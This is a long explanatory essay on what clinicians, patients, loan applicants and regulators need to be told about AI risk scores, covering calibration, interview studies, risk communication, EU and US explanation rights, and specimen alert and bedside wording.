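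The best-calibrated confidence score may not lead people to the best decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022), Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou studied how people combine an AI's advice with their own opinion, then adjusted the AI's stated confidence to account for this. They found in four tasks that people could make better final decisions when the AI overstated its confidence.

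A false risk score can lead to a better decision than an accurate one, because people often give advice too little weight. Suppose a nurse estimates a patient's risk at 0.06 and moves halfway towards whatever score the model gives. If the true risk is 0.30, an accurate score takes her to 0.18, just below the threshold for calling the doctor, so she doesn't call. A false score of 0.40 takes her to 0.23, so she makes the call, which is the better decision at the true risk.

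Inflating the scores is hard to recommend on a ward. A colleague who takes them at face value would overestimate the risk, and the false number might end up in the patient's record. Once nurses learned that the scores were inflated, they would probably discount them further, and the hospital would have lost the scores' calibration, the one property it could check. Training nurses to give the score more weight, or telling them that 0.30 is high enough to call, would address the same problem honestly.

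A more useful improvement on ordinary calibration accounts for what the nurse knows. Suppose that half of the patients scored 0.30 look unwell to their nurses and have a risk of 0.50, while the other half look fine and have a risk of 0.10. The score is calibrated, but a nurse who follows it calls the doctor for all of them, including those who look fine and whose risk is below the threshold for calling, while a nurse who ignores it loses whatever the model has learned from the records.

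Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that with ordinary calibrated scores, the best policy may require people to trust a lower score more than a higher one, which few would think to do. Multicalibration over groups defined by the person's own confidence is enough to remove this problem. On the ward, the hospital would record how worried each nurse was before she saw the score, and check calibration separately for worried and unworried nurses. If nurses' judgements were consistent enough to be worth recording, the model could then give 0.50 for a patient who looks unwell and 0.10 for one who looks fine.

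## What clinicians need to be told

Experiments can show which displays improve decisions, but researchers first have to choose what to display, and they have mostly done so by asking clinicians. Clinicians usually ask for the certainty of the prediction, the features that produced it, and some background on the model.

### What clinicians ask for

That list goes back to *What Clinicians Want* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2019). The study interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The interviews used hypothetical tools. The intensive care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about, and the emergency clinicians imagined a high risk score for a patient who looked well.

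The clinicians wanted to see the features behind a prediction so that they could compare them with their own judgement, especially when they disagreed with the prediction. They also wanted a certainty score, and suggested that the system could report only the results it was very certain of, since false alarms already tired them. They wanted to know what information the model lacked and where it might fall short, and would accept an inaccurate model if they knew why it was inaccurate. Most of them already knew something about machine learning, so other clinicians might have asked for different things.

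*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the case of the patient on the ward. In it, 39 nurses and physicians saw five synthetic patients, with a neural network's predictions for the same outcome as in her case. Each prediction came with a feature attribution, a counterfactual and a rule listing conditions that were enough to keep the risk high. On a scale from −2 to 2, participants rated how much they agreed that each type of explanation had increased their trust in the model. Attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30, all between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". Thirty of the 39 participants wanted only the top few features, and 18 wanted more than one type of explanation.

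Brown and colleagues recommend that hospitals give priority to feature attributions, but their study did not include confidence scores or training-data provenance among the options. It can therefore show only that clinicians preferred attributions to counterfactuals and rules.

Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, found the same preference among 11 Dutch clinicians from several specialties, who liked being able to take in an attribution at a glance. That simplicity also made some of them suspicious, and one called it "not believable" for a complex decision. Five brought up the model's background, such as its training data and validation, without being asked, which is better evidence of a need than agreement with a questionnaire item.

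In a second Dutch study, *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts, asking directly about background information. The clinicians wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the training population, including who had been left out of it. They found the AUC hard to interpret and preferred to see false positives and false negatives. Of three sample documents, they liked the model card least. Their favourite was the first page of Model Facts, a short label inspired by the fact boxes for medicines, but it omitted the size of the training data and the exclusion criteria.

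*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known figures on whether clinicians want to know how certain a recommendation is. Of 23 professionals treating people with cancer and COVID-19, 20 (87%) wanted to know which features contributed to a recommendation, and 22 (96%) wanted to know its uncertainty. Ten strongly agreed that they wanted to know the uncertainty, the highest number for any item. The paper concludes in one heading that uncertainty mattered more than features, but the difference was not statistically significant.

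Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, tested whether conflicting explanations would put clinicians off. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them alerts for two patients, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that later set off the ward's ordinary alarm, but the second method's three factors did not include it. The conflict did not worry most participants, as long as the alert was right. Twelve of the 14 said an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and be weighed with everything else they knew.

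This is only partly reassuring about the disagreement between attribution methods, because both alerts were correct and the participants knew it. A clinician who doesn't yet know whether an alert is right might reasonably treat two conflicting explanations as a warning, or pick the one that fits what she already believes.

### Different moments and different jobs

A committee choosing a system has weeks to read about it, and needs its intended use, its provenance record and results from hospitals like the committee's own. Mingels and colleagues cite a breast cancer tool designed to estimate the risk of recurrence after treatment. Others used it for decisions about the first treatment, with poor results. A clear statement of the tool's purpose might have prevented this, whereas an explanation of each prediction would not have.

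In the first weeks of use, clinicians are deciding how much to trust the system. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most then and for junior staff, and less once people have seen whether the alerts are right. The clinicians in Toronto also said they would keep using a tool if it was repeatedly right about their own patients.

Personal experience is an unreliable guide, though. Suppose a nurse receives 20 alerts, all with a well-calibrated score of 0.30. She should expect six of the patients to deteriorate, but there is about a 22% chance that three or fewer will, or nine or more. She could easily conclude that a good model is useless, or that it is much better than it is. The hospital can correct this by regularly giving staff the results for all its alerts.

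Clinicians have little time to read each alert. If a nurse gets a dozen in a night, an extra minute of reading for each takes 12 minutes from her patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues found that, for this reason, counterfactuals and examples of similar patients were unwelcome in intensive care. They also point out that a correct explanation can be useless. Highlighting a patient's age, for example, doesn't help if doctors would do the same thing at any age. A sensible test for each item on the alert is whether it could change what the nurse does next.

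After an error, reviewers again have time, but they need different information: the inputs the model received that night, when staff recorded them, which version of the model was running and what the nurse saw. Röber and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals and rules suit this kind of detailed analysis. Someone also has to be responsible for the review. Mingels (2026) reanalysed the Dutch interviews and reports that clinicians had limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors.

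Clinicians' needs also depend on their job. Physicians in the study by Brown and colleagues considered explanations more important after using them, while nurses' views did not change. The researchers suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to alter. But nurses also have to persuade doctors to come. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* notes that nurses find it hard to justify a concern when the vital signs haven't changed or the score is below its threshold. A short list of abnormal readings is useful to nurses mainly because they can cite it when they phone a doctor.

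A score can also count against a clinician who disagrees with it. One Australian doctor expected predictions to become "bargaining chips" between teams, because people trust a number over someone's intuition. According to *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration*, warning scores rarely include bedside observations such as agitation or a change in mental state. If a doctor and a nurse disagree about a patient with a low score, both need to know what the score leaves out.

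### The case for reliability metadata

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that physicians mainly need help judging how much to rely on each piece of advice, and that conventional post hoc explanations don't provide it. They want systems to supply "reliability metadata": calibrated confidence scores, warnings when a patient is unlike the training cases, and relevant past cases for comparison. Some of these indicators describe the whole model, and others a single prediction.

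Peracchio, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *RelAI*, built a tool of this kind. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a case into a few numbers and then rebuild it. The network rebuilds familiar cases well, so a large rebuilding error suggests that the patient is unlike those in the training data. A second model estimates how well the main model performs on similar patients.

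An estimate based on only a few similar patients can be misleading. If three of the four most similar past patients with an alert deteriorated, the rate is 75%. A simple correction is to add ten hypothetical patients who deteriorate at the hospital's overall rate. If that rate is 30%, the estimate becomes (3 + 3)/(4 + 10), or 43%. *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI* (Cabitza, 2026) compares a direct estimate with one adjusted in a broadly similar way, and treats a large gap between them as a sign that the local evidence is insufficient or misleading.

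The proposal rests on three premises. The first is that clinicians care more about whether advice is reliable than about how the model produced it. The Australian interviews support this, since participants cared more about accuracy than about agreement between explanations. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues, 2026) also supports it. This case study followed a Norwegian team for 18 months as it developed a system to predict cerebral palsy from videos of infants. Attribution methods and similar techniques had not given clinicians satisfactory explanations. A simple graph of the predictions worked better, because the three clinicians involved could compare it with their own assessments. But this also shows that they wanted something they could examine, not just a reliability figure.

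Another premise is that the reliability information is accurate. Calibration can fail in a new hospital, so *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* calls for probabilities that clinicians can trust in the setting where they will use them. Language models often fail to meet this requirement. In *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, a model's average confidence was about 74 out of 100 when it was right and 73 when it was wrong. A warning about unusual patients can detect covariate shift but not concept shift.

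The last premise is that clinicians will use the information well, but the experiments with confidence scores gave mixed results, so reliability metadata needs testing as much as attributions do. Its one practical advantage is that a hospital can check a stated risk of 30% by counting outcomes, which it can't do for an attribution such as "lactate +0.125". *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2026) similarly argues that trust should rest on validation and on studies of a model's effects.

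### Attributions as a reason to check the record

Even if attributions are poor explanations, they can help a nurse find a mistake in the data. Suppose someone typed this patient's breathing rate as 42 instead of 24, or the lactate of 3.1 is 20 hours old and the software has carried it forward. The nurse can't check all 97 inputs, but she can check the three ranked highest. If the doubtful reading is among them, she can catch the error even if the exact share attributed to it is meaningless.

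This use avoids several problems with attributions. The nurse only has to look at the lactate reading and perhaps repeat it, without working out how the model treats lactate or assuming that lactate is making the patient ill. This use also matches what the Australian clinicians said explanations were for.

An attribution can still give a decisive feature a score of zero, so the nurse may miss an error in that feature's value. It also can't show information the model never received. If the listed readings prove correct, the nurse may be tempted to stop checking, even though the prediction could be wrong.

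Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainable AI in healthcare* that many people want causal explanations, which these methods often can't provide. A nurse could therefore mistake a list labelled "Reasons for this alert" for a diagnosis, so a label such as "Readings to check" is safer.

### How far a preference is evidence of benefit

Wysocki and colleagues then gave their participants what most had asked for. All 23 decided whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients, with recommendations from a tool called CORONET. For the first five, they saw only a recommendation and a score. For the other five, they also saw a chart of feature attributions and a plot comparing the patient with those in the training data.

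The explanations did not significantly improve trust, satisfaction or understanding. Six participants said the tool was more helpful for making safe decisions with explanations, and six said it was less helpful. With explanations, the median decision time fell from 48 to 38 seconds when participants agreed with CORONET and rose from 61 to 84 seconds when they disagreed, though the rise was not statistically significant. The explained cases always came second, so practice may account for the faster agreement, but it would not account for the slower disagreement. The pattern suggests that people read explanations more critically when they already have doubts.

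The study deliberately included two patients for whom CORONET's recommendation was wrong. CORONET assesses only the severity of COVID-19, and both patients needed admission because of complications of cancer treatment. Without explanations, 15 of the 23 clinicians wrongly discharged the first patient. With explanations, 11 wrongly discharged the second. Because the patients were different, the lower number doesn't show that explanations helped. In both cases, the most useful information would have been that CORONET doesn't account for cancer emergencies. A chart of the features it uses could not show this.

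In the study by Brown and colleagues, attributions led participants to change an average of 0.81 places in their list of the five most important features, compared with 0.54 for counterfactuals. The researchers see this as a sign that explanations could improve decisions, but they didn't check whether the new lists were better. All five patients were at high risk, so the study can't show whether any explanation would have helped someone reject a false alert.

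Clinicians know how much time they have, which readings they can act on and which words they don't understand, so designers should rely on what they say about these things. They are much less able to tell whether an explanation is faithful, or whether it has made them better at spotting errors. Familiarity may also affect which explanations they prefer. Two of the clinicians interviewed by Röber and colleagues said they might prefer attributions because they had seen them before. These seven studies include only 108 clinicians, many of whom volunteered because they were interested in AI.

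### A specimen for the patient on the ward

The alert at two in the morning could look like this, with invented times and earlier readings:

> Her risk of dying on the ward or being moved to intensive care in the next 24 hours is 30%. Alerts start at 20%. In this hospital, about 3 in 10 patients with this score deteriorated. The readings to check are her breathing rate, which was 24 a minute at 01:40, up from 18 at 20:00, and her lactate, which was 3.1 at 21:30 and has not been repeated. The score does not include new confusion, how she looks or what her family reports. See her now and call the ward doctor.

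The first line names the event and the period because "high risk" could mean anything from a fall to a death. A percentage means little unless someone has checked it locally, so the second line should show whether the hospital has done so.

The alert gives the time of each reading so that the nurse can spot an old or mistyped value. It also includes earlier values, because a rise is more informative than a single number. A nurse quoted in *Perception of AI Symptom Models in Oncology Nursing* wanted to know "what was their trend before". The alert omits how much each reading contributed to the score, since the nurse can't check or act on that information.

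The list of what the score leaves out addresses the problem with CORONET. If the patient's daughter says that her mother isn't herself tonight, the nurse can tell that the score doesn't account for this and consider it alongside the 30% risk. The final line states the action because the hospital decided, when it set the threshold, that a 20% risk justifies a visit.

A warning that the patient is unlike the training cases should appear only when it applies. The Dutch clinicians worried that people would stop reading pop-ups. Nurses would likewise learn to skip a permanent line confirming that the patient is typical.

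Other information can be one click away, for the nurse if she has time or for the doctor who comes to see the patient.

| One click away | Reason |
|---|---|
| A graph of her score and vital signs since admission | Ten of the 14 Australian clinicians wanted data they could act on, such as trends, and a sudden rise may call for a different response from a slow one |
| Her score if the lactate were 1.5: 18%, so no alert | It shows that the alert depends on a test the nurse can repeat, though a normal result would not prove that she is well |
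| False alarms and missed cases among patients over 70 in this hospital | A good overall result can hide a poor one for her age group, and clinicians find these figures clearer than an AUC |
| Whom the model learned from and whom the developers excluded | The doctor may know something unusual about her that the automatic warning can't detect |
| Every input, with its time and any missing values | The error may be in a reading that the short list left out |

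Neither place includes examples of similar past patients, although Cabitza and Parimbelli recommend them. A handful of cases can mislead by chance, and the count of 3 in 10 summarises many more patients in less space. Examples would be more useful in a diagnostic tool, where a doctor has time to compare cases.

Training should cover whatever is the same for every alert, since repeating it at the bedside wastes time. Staff should learn that most alerts at this level will be false even if the model is working properly, or they may stop trusting it after a few nights of false alerts. They should know that the model was trained to predict deaths and transfers to intensive care, because a patient who has declined intensive care could be very ill without fitting that pattern. They should also learn, preferably through an example such as vasopressors, that a listed reading may not be the cause of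 the illness.

Nurses should practise on some cases where the model is wrong, including a sick patient with a score of 10%. Otherwise they may take a low score as a reason not to call. They should also record how worried they are whenever they take a patient's vital signs, because once an alert tells them the score is above 20%, their opinion is no longer independent. Staff need to know who reviews errors, and the reviewer needs a saved copy of what the nurse saw. The score may have changed by morning, and without the copy nobody could tell whether the model, the data or the response was at fault.

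## What patients and applicants need to be told

Minutes after the alert, a nurse and a doctor are at the patient's bedside, and the patient and her daughter want to know why. Showing them the nurse's display wouldn't help much, since neither can judge whether a lactate of 3.1 needs repeating. They also need an explanation for different purposes than the nurse does. A person affected by a score may need one to consent to something, take part in a choice, contest an error or find out what she could change.

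| Purpose | What the person needs to know | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting | What the software does, who decides, and how well it works for people like her | Provenance and local test results, in a sentence or two |
| Choosing | What is likely to happen under each option | A calibrated probability for each option |
| Contesting an error | Which facts about her the system used, and where they came from | A full list of inputs; an attribution can suggest which to check first |
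| Knowing what to change | Which realistic change would alter the decision | A counterfactual |

A patient whose chest infection worsens overnight can hardly consent to monitoring software then, and switching it off for her alone could make her less safe. The hospital can instead tell patients on admission what the software predicts, how it performed in local tests, and that staff make the decisions. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, note that ethical and legal frameworks increasingly expect doctors to tell patients about AI in their care, but that no established standard exists for doing so. Consent matters more for what is done after the software raises an alert, such as a move to intensive care.

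To contest an error, a patient needs the provenance of her own data rather than that of the training data. She might notice that her record lists a heart condition she has never had, just as a loan applicant might spot a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. An attribution limited to the top few features could omit the false entry. A confidence score would not reveal it either, because the score can be 99% even when the input data is wrong.

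A fluent account of the model's reasons could even make errors harder to spot. In the dermatology trial, written explanations made members of the public less accurate when the AI was wrong, even though they could see the mole themselves.

### Stating a risk

In 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. New York was the only city where most people chose the standard meaning, that it rains on 3 of 10 days like tomorrow. People in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan preferred the interpretation that it would rain for 30% of the time. A patient told that she has a "30% risk of deterioration" could similarly think that she will get 30% worse. Telling her that 30 of 100 patients like her will deteriorate avoids the problem, because it is clear that the number counts patients.

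Counts of this kind, called natural frequencies, help most when people have to combine several numbers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients on a ward deteriorate, and the software sends alerts for 40 of them and for 120 of the other 950. People can easily see that 40 of the 160 alerts, or one in four, are right. Working this out from the percentages (5%, 80% and 12.6%) takes a formula that few people know.

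A 2011 Cochrane review by Elie Akl and colleagues found that people understood natural frequencies better than percentages. The evidence is less clear for simple risks. In a randomised trial that Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz published the same year, nearly 3,000 US adults understood the benefits and harms of drugs slightly better from percentages. A hospital can reasonably give both, as in "30 of 100, or 30%".

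It should also use the same total for every option. Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that people rated cancer as riskier when told it kills 1,286 of 10,000 people than when told it kills 24.14 of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high.

Relative risks are more likely to mislead than absolute risks. In 1995, British authorities warned that some contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The absolute risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill, and by one estimate the scare led to 13,000 additional abortions. If 5% of ward patients deteriorate, a doctor could truthfully tell the daughter of a patient with a 30% risk that her mother has "six times the average risk". The daughter would probably not guess that 70 of 100 such patients don't deteriorate.

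People seem to accept being told about uncertainty fairly well. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported in 2020 that adding a numerical range to a figure reduced trust only slightly, while vague words such as "there is some uncertainty" reduced it more. But in experiments that Paul Han and colleagues published in 2011, a range around a person's cancer risk increased worry, especially when the range was given in text rather than in a picture.

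The range for the patient on the ward would be narrow. If 300 of 1,000 past patients with her score deteriorated, the 95% interval would be about 27 to 33 in 100. But this interval leaves out larger uncertainties about which patients count as "like this".

### What "like this" hides

The hospital counted patients with the same score, who may otherwise have little in common. One could be a 35-year-old with very low blood pressure and another a 90-year-old with a mild fever. Grouping the patient with people of similar frailty or lactate levels instead would change the figure, and neither grouping uses her daughter's remark that her mother isn't herself tonight.

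The 30 patients also deteriorated despite treatment, so the figure doesn't show what would happen if staff did nothing, or whether intensive care would help her.

Finally, "deteriorated" combines two different outcomes. Suppose 25 of the 30 moved to intensive care and 5 died on the ward. A daughter who hears only the total might think her mother has a 30% chance of dying tonight. The hospital should give the two numbers separately. The phrase "patients on this ward with the same score" is also more accurate than "patients like you".

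### How a wrong number distorts a choice

Miscalibration matters even more when the patient has to choose a treatment. Suppose a drug prevents a relapse in 20 of 100 patients and causes a serious side effect in 10. If w is how bad the side effect is for a particular patient compared with a relapse, the drug is worth taking when

w × (risk of the side effect) < 0.20.

At the true side-effect risk of 10%, the drug is the right choice for every patient whose w, the badness of the side effect relative to a relapse, is below 2. If the software puts the risk at 30%, that limit falls to about 0.67. A patient who considers the side effect as bad as a relapse (w = 1) should take the drug, but she will refuse it because of the false estimate and may never find out that it was wrong.

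The difference in risk between real drugs can be small enough for such an error to reverse the choice. *Artificial Intelligence in Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* (Ghimpău, Timar and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which 7.1% of patients on zanubrutinib developed an irregular heartbeat, compared with 17.0% on ibrutinib. If software tripled only the first figure, to 21.3%, zanubrutinib would look riskier than ibrutinib. If it tripled both, the order would be right, but the gap would grow from about 10 percentage points to 30, and a patient might accept too many other disadvantages to avoid ibrutinib.

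In another trial that Ghimpău and colleagues cite, 909 patients had one of three treatments, and after three years the disease had not progressed in 79% to 81% of each group. With so little difference in effectiveness, the choice can depend on side effects, the length of treatment and what the patient values. Ghimpău and colleagues recommend calculating the risks first and then asking about preferences, instead of building preferences into the model. They also warn that a model may predict a patient's outcome accurately without showing which treatment would be better for her, because that requires an estimate for each treatment.

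### What patients want and whom they trust

*Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data* (Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar) says that patients need clear risk assessments, treatment options and the reasoning behind recommendations, in simple and personal terms. But the review also found that researchers have rarely involved patients in evaluating explanations, so there is less evidence about what patients need than about what clinicians need.

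Patients may care more about the people using the software than about how it works. In interviews for *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, trust in AI depended on good past experiences of care, the expertise of staff and knowing that a professional was accountable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a similar argument, that patients trust technology if their doctors recommend it, and the opposite view, that nobody can trust their health to decisions reached by an unknown process. The interviews support the first view as a description of how patients behave, but this trust doesn't protect patients if their doctors are wrong about the software.

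Schaffernak and colleagues tested how a doctor's use of AI affects trust. In two experiments, members of the German public imagined being patients at four eye clinic appointments. The doctor used no AI, used AI that only highlighted features in images of the eye, or used AI that also suggested a diagnosis. In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis.

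The second experiment, with 570 people, also varied whether the doctor made an assessment before looking at the AI's output.

| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decisions (1 to 7) | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| Highlighting, seen with the images | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| Highlighting, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Suggested diagnosis, seen with the images | 4.87 | 5.38 |
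| Suggested diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

A suggested diagnosis reduced trust only when the doctor saw it together with the images. Participants' comments suggest a reason. Many feared that a wrong suggestion would sway the doctor, and some wanted the doctor to state a diagnosis first. Their fear is reasonable, since the dermatology trial found that doctors deferred more to the AI when they saw its answer first and got written explanations. Several participants also wanted to know more about the system and its results.

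Willingness to follow the advice varied less, and in the first experiment it did not differ significantly. Every imagined appointment ended with worrying news that called for action, so people may have wanted to play safe whatever they thought of the AI. The participants were 25 years old on average, and most were employees studying part-time, so their answers may not apply to a 71-year-old who is seriously ill. The researchers excluded 189 of the second experiment's 850 respondents for misremembering how the doctor had used AI. Including them didn't change the overall pattern, but many real patients might miss the distinction too.

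AI that monitors staff can make them look more competent. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot. Participants rated the technician's expertise higher when AI checked the scan automatically than when the technician worked alone or had to ask the AI for help. In a combined analysis with an earlier study of academic advisers, experts' mistakes lowered people's opinion of the experts but had less effect on trust in the AI that helped correct those mistakes.

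The patient or her daughter may also ask a chatbot what the doctor meant. Most participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* said that AI had maintained or increased their trust in their doctors, either by agreeing with the doctor or by putting a brief technical explanation into plainer language. Agreement is weak evidence that the doctor is right if the doctor and the AI rely on the same incomplete description of the symptoms. But patients' use of AI to simplify explanations shows that they often leave without one they understand.

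On the ward, the staff can tell the patient that a software alert brought the doctor to her bedside, and that the doctor then examined her and decided what to do. They can't truthfully say that the doctor reached an independent opinion before the alert.

### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them in some cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to see the personal data an organisation holds about them and, for such automated decisions, to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved".

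The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator had turned down a customer, known as CK, because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but refused to say more, citing trade secrets. Yet the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

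The CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. The court added that it might be enough to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a feature attribution. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

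These rights probably give the patient on the ward less than they gave CK, because a nurse and a doctor decide what happens after the alert. But according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when making or ending a contract. A patient might try a similar argument against a hospital whose staff nearly always followed the score. Whatever the outcome, she could still ask for her personal data and check them for mistakes.

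Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a right to an explanation even when the decision isn't fully automated. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, and the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes credit scoring and emergency triage. A ward deterioration model would normally count as high-risk under a different annex, because it is a medical device, so the patient probably can't use Article 86.

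The right's start date is not entirely clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives it as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, but the date for Article 86 did not change. The right therefore already exists on paper, but it depends on a category that has no legal effect yet.

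Under another amended provision, the Act's high-risk duties generally apply to a system already on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that this exemption can also cover further units of the same model. Read literally, the provision could let a private lender avoid Article 86 for as long as it keeps its old model, though the GDPR would still apply.

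### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the required score isn't enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules for many lenders, used to provide guidance on applying them to AI. A 2022 circular covered complex algorithms, and in Circular 2023-03 the CFPB warned lenders not to choose reasons from a sample form if those reasons did not match the real ones. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the CFPB (2025) withdrew many of the documents it had issued since 2011.

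The duty remains because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The law firm Krieg DeVault writes that a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. But applicants have lost the regulator's published view of how specific the reasons must be when a lender uses such technology.

Regulation B's official commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons a lender gives when a scoring system rejects an applicant. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Both methods are feature attributions, but they use different baselines and so can produce different reasons.

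Suppose an applicant scores 570 and needs 600. People who only just pass score 605 on average. Compared with them, she loses 40 points for a short credit history and 35 for using 90% of her card limit, and gains 40 for steady employment. The main reason for her rejection is therefore her short credit history, followed by her card balance. But if applicants in general use 80% of their limits, she loses only 7 points for her balance compared with them, and it could drop off the list of reasons she is given.

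### The main reason and the best change

The largest contributor to the applicant's low score, her short credit history, is the hardest to change. If people who only just pass have eight years of credit history and she has two, she would need to wait six years to gain those 40 points. Reducing her card balance to 40% of her limit, the average for that group, would raise her score to 605, which is enough to pass, and might take a few months. A notice that compares her with all applicants might not mention her card balance.

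Acting on a reason can also backfire. Suppose another applicant is told that she has too many credit cards. She owes $3,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000. If she closes a card with a $5,000 limit and no balance, she will be using 60% of her limit instead of 30%, and her score may fall. A counterfactual can avoid this problem, but only if the lender changes all the affected inputs together when it runs the model.

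A lender could reply that a refusal notice has to explain a past decision, and that advice on getting approved is a different service. A notice that listed only what was easy to change would omit the short credit history that counted most against the applicant, and would make it harder for her to spot a mistaken or discriminatory reason. This is a good argument for keeping the main reasons in the notice, but the lender could still add a counterfactual.

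The lender might also worry about making promises. By the time the applicant has paid off her debt, she may have lost her job, or the lender may have retrained its model. The lender could address this by dating the statement and saying that approval isn't guaranteed.

A harder objection is that applicants could game the score. An applicant might move a balance for a month to an account the lender can't see, which would raise her score without making her more likely to repay. Lenders can reduce this risk by suggesting only changes that improve a person's ability to repay, such as paying off debt. To do that, they would have to know which features affect repayment and which only predict it.

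### A specimen for the patient

At the bedside, the doctor should start with what is happening to the patient and what the staff will do about it. Not everyone wants to hear a probability of death at two in the morning, so the doctor should ask before giving the numbers. Like the nurse's alert, the explanation leaves out each reading's share of the score. It also leaves out any advice on lowering the score, since that wouldn't treat her infection. If the daughter is there and the patient agrees, the doctor can speak to both of them:

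> You are breathing faster than you were this evening, and one of your blood tests was a little high. We have come to see whether your infection is getting worse. A computer program checks the readings of everyone on this ward, and it prompted us to look at you, but it doesn't decide your treatment. I have examined you, and I would like to repeat the blood test now. Would you like to know the numbers? Of every 100 patients on this ward with the same score, about 70 were still stable a day later, about 25 had moved to intensive care and 5 had died. They had different illnesses, so I can't tell you which group you will be in. We will watch you closely tonight. The program has no information about how you feel or what your daughter has noticed. Has anything changed since this evening? You can also ask to see the readings it used and tell us if any look wrong.

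## What regulators need, and whether testing can replace explanation

A regulator has to decide whether the model should be used on the ward at all, so it needs to know how often the scores are wrong across all the patients the model will score, which groups the errors affect, and what staff do when they see a score. The doctor at the bedside has to explain one alert, and even a good explanation of that alert can't provide this information.

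### What British regulators wanted

The UK's medical-device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has tried out AI explanations itself. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with a group of 18 experts, five of them from the MHRA. The group examined three models that predicted heart attacks, built on the records of 10,000 synthetic people. The models were a logistic regression, which is a readable weighted sum; a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees; and a neural network.

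The regulators showed little interest in why a model had made a particular prediction. They mainly wanted to be sure that clinicians could use explanations of individual predictions safely. They found global explanations, which rank the features that matter most across all cases, more useful. They also wanted the documentation to name the groups for which a model does worse and the situations in which it fails.

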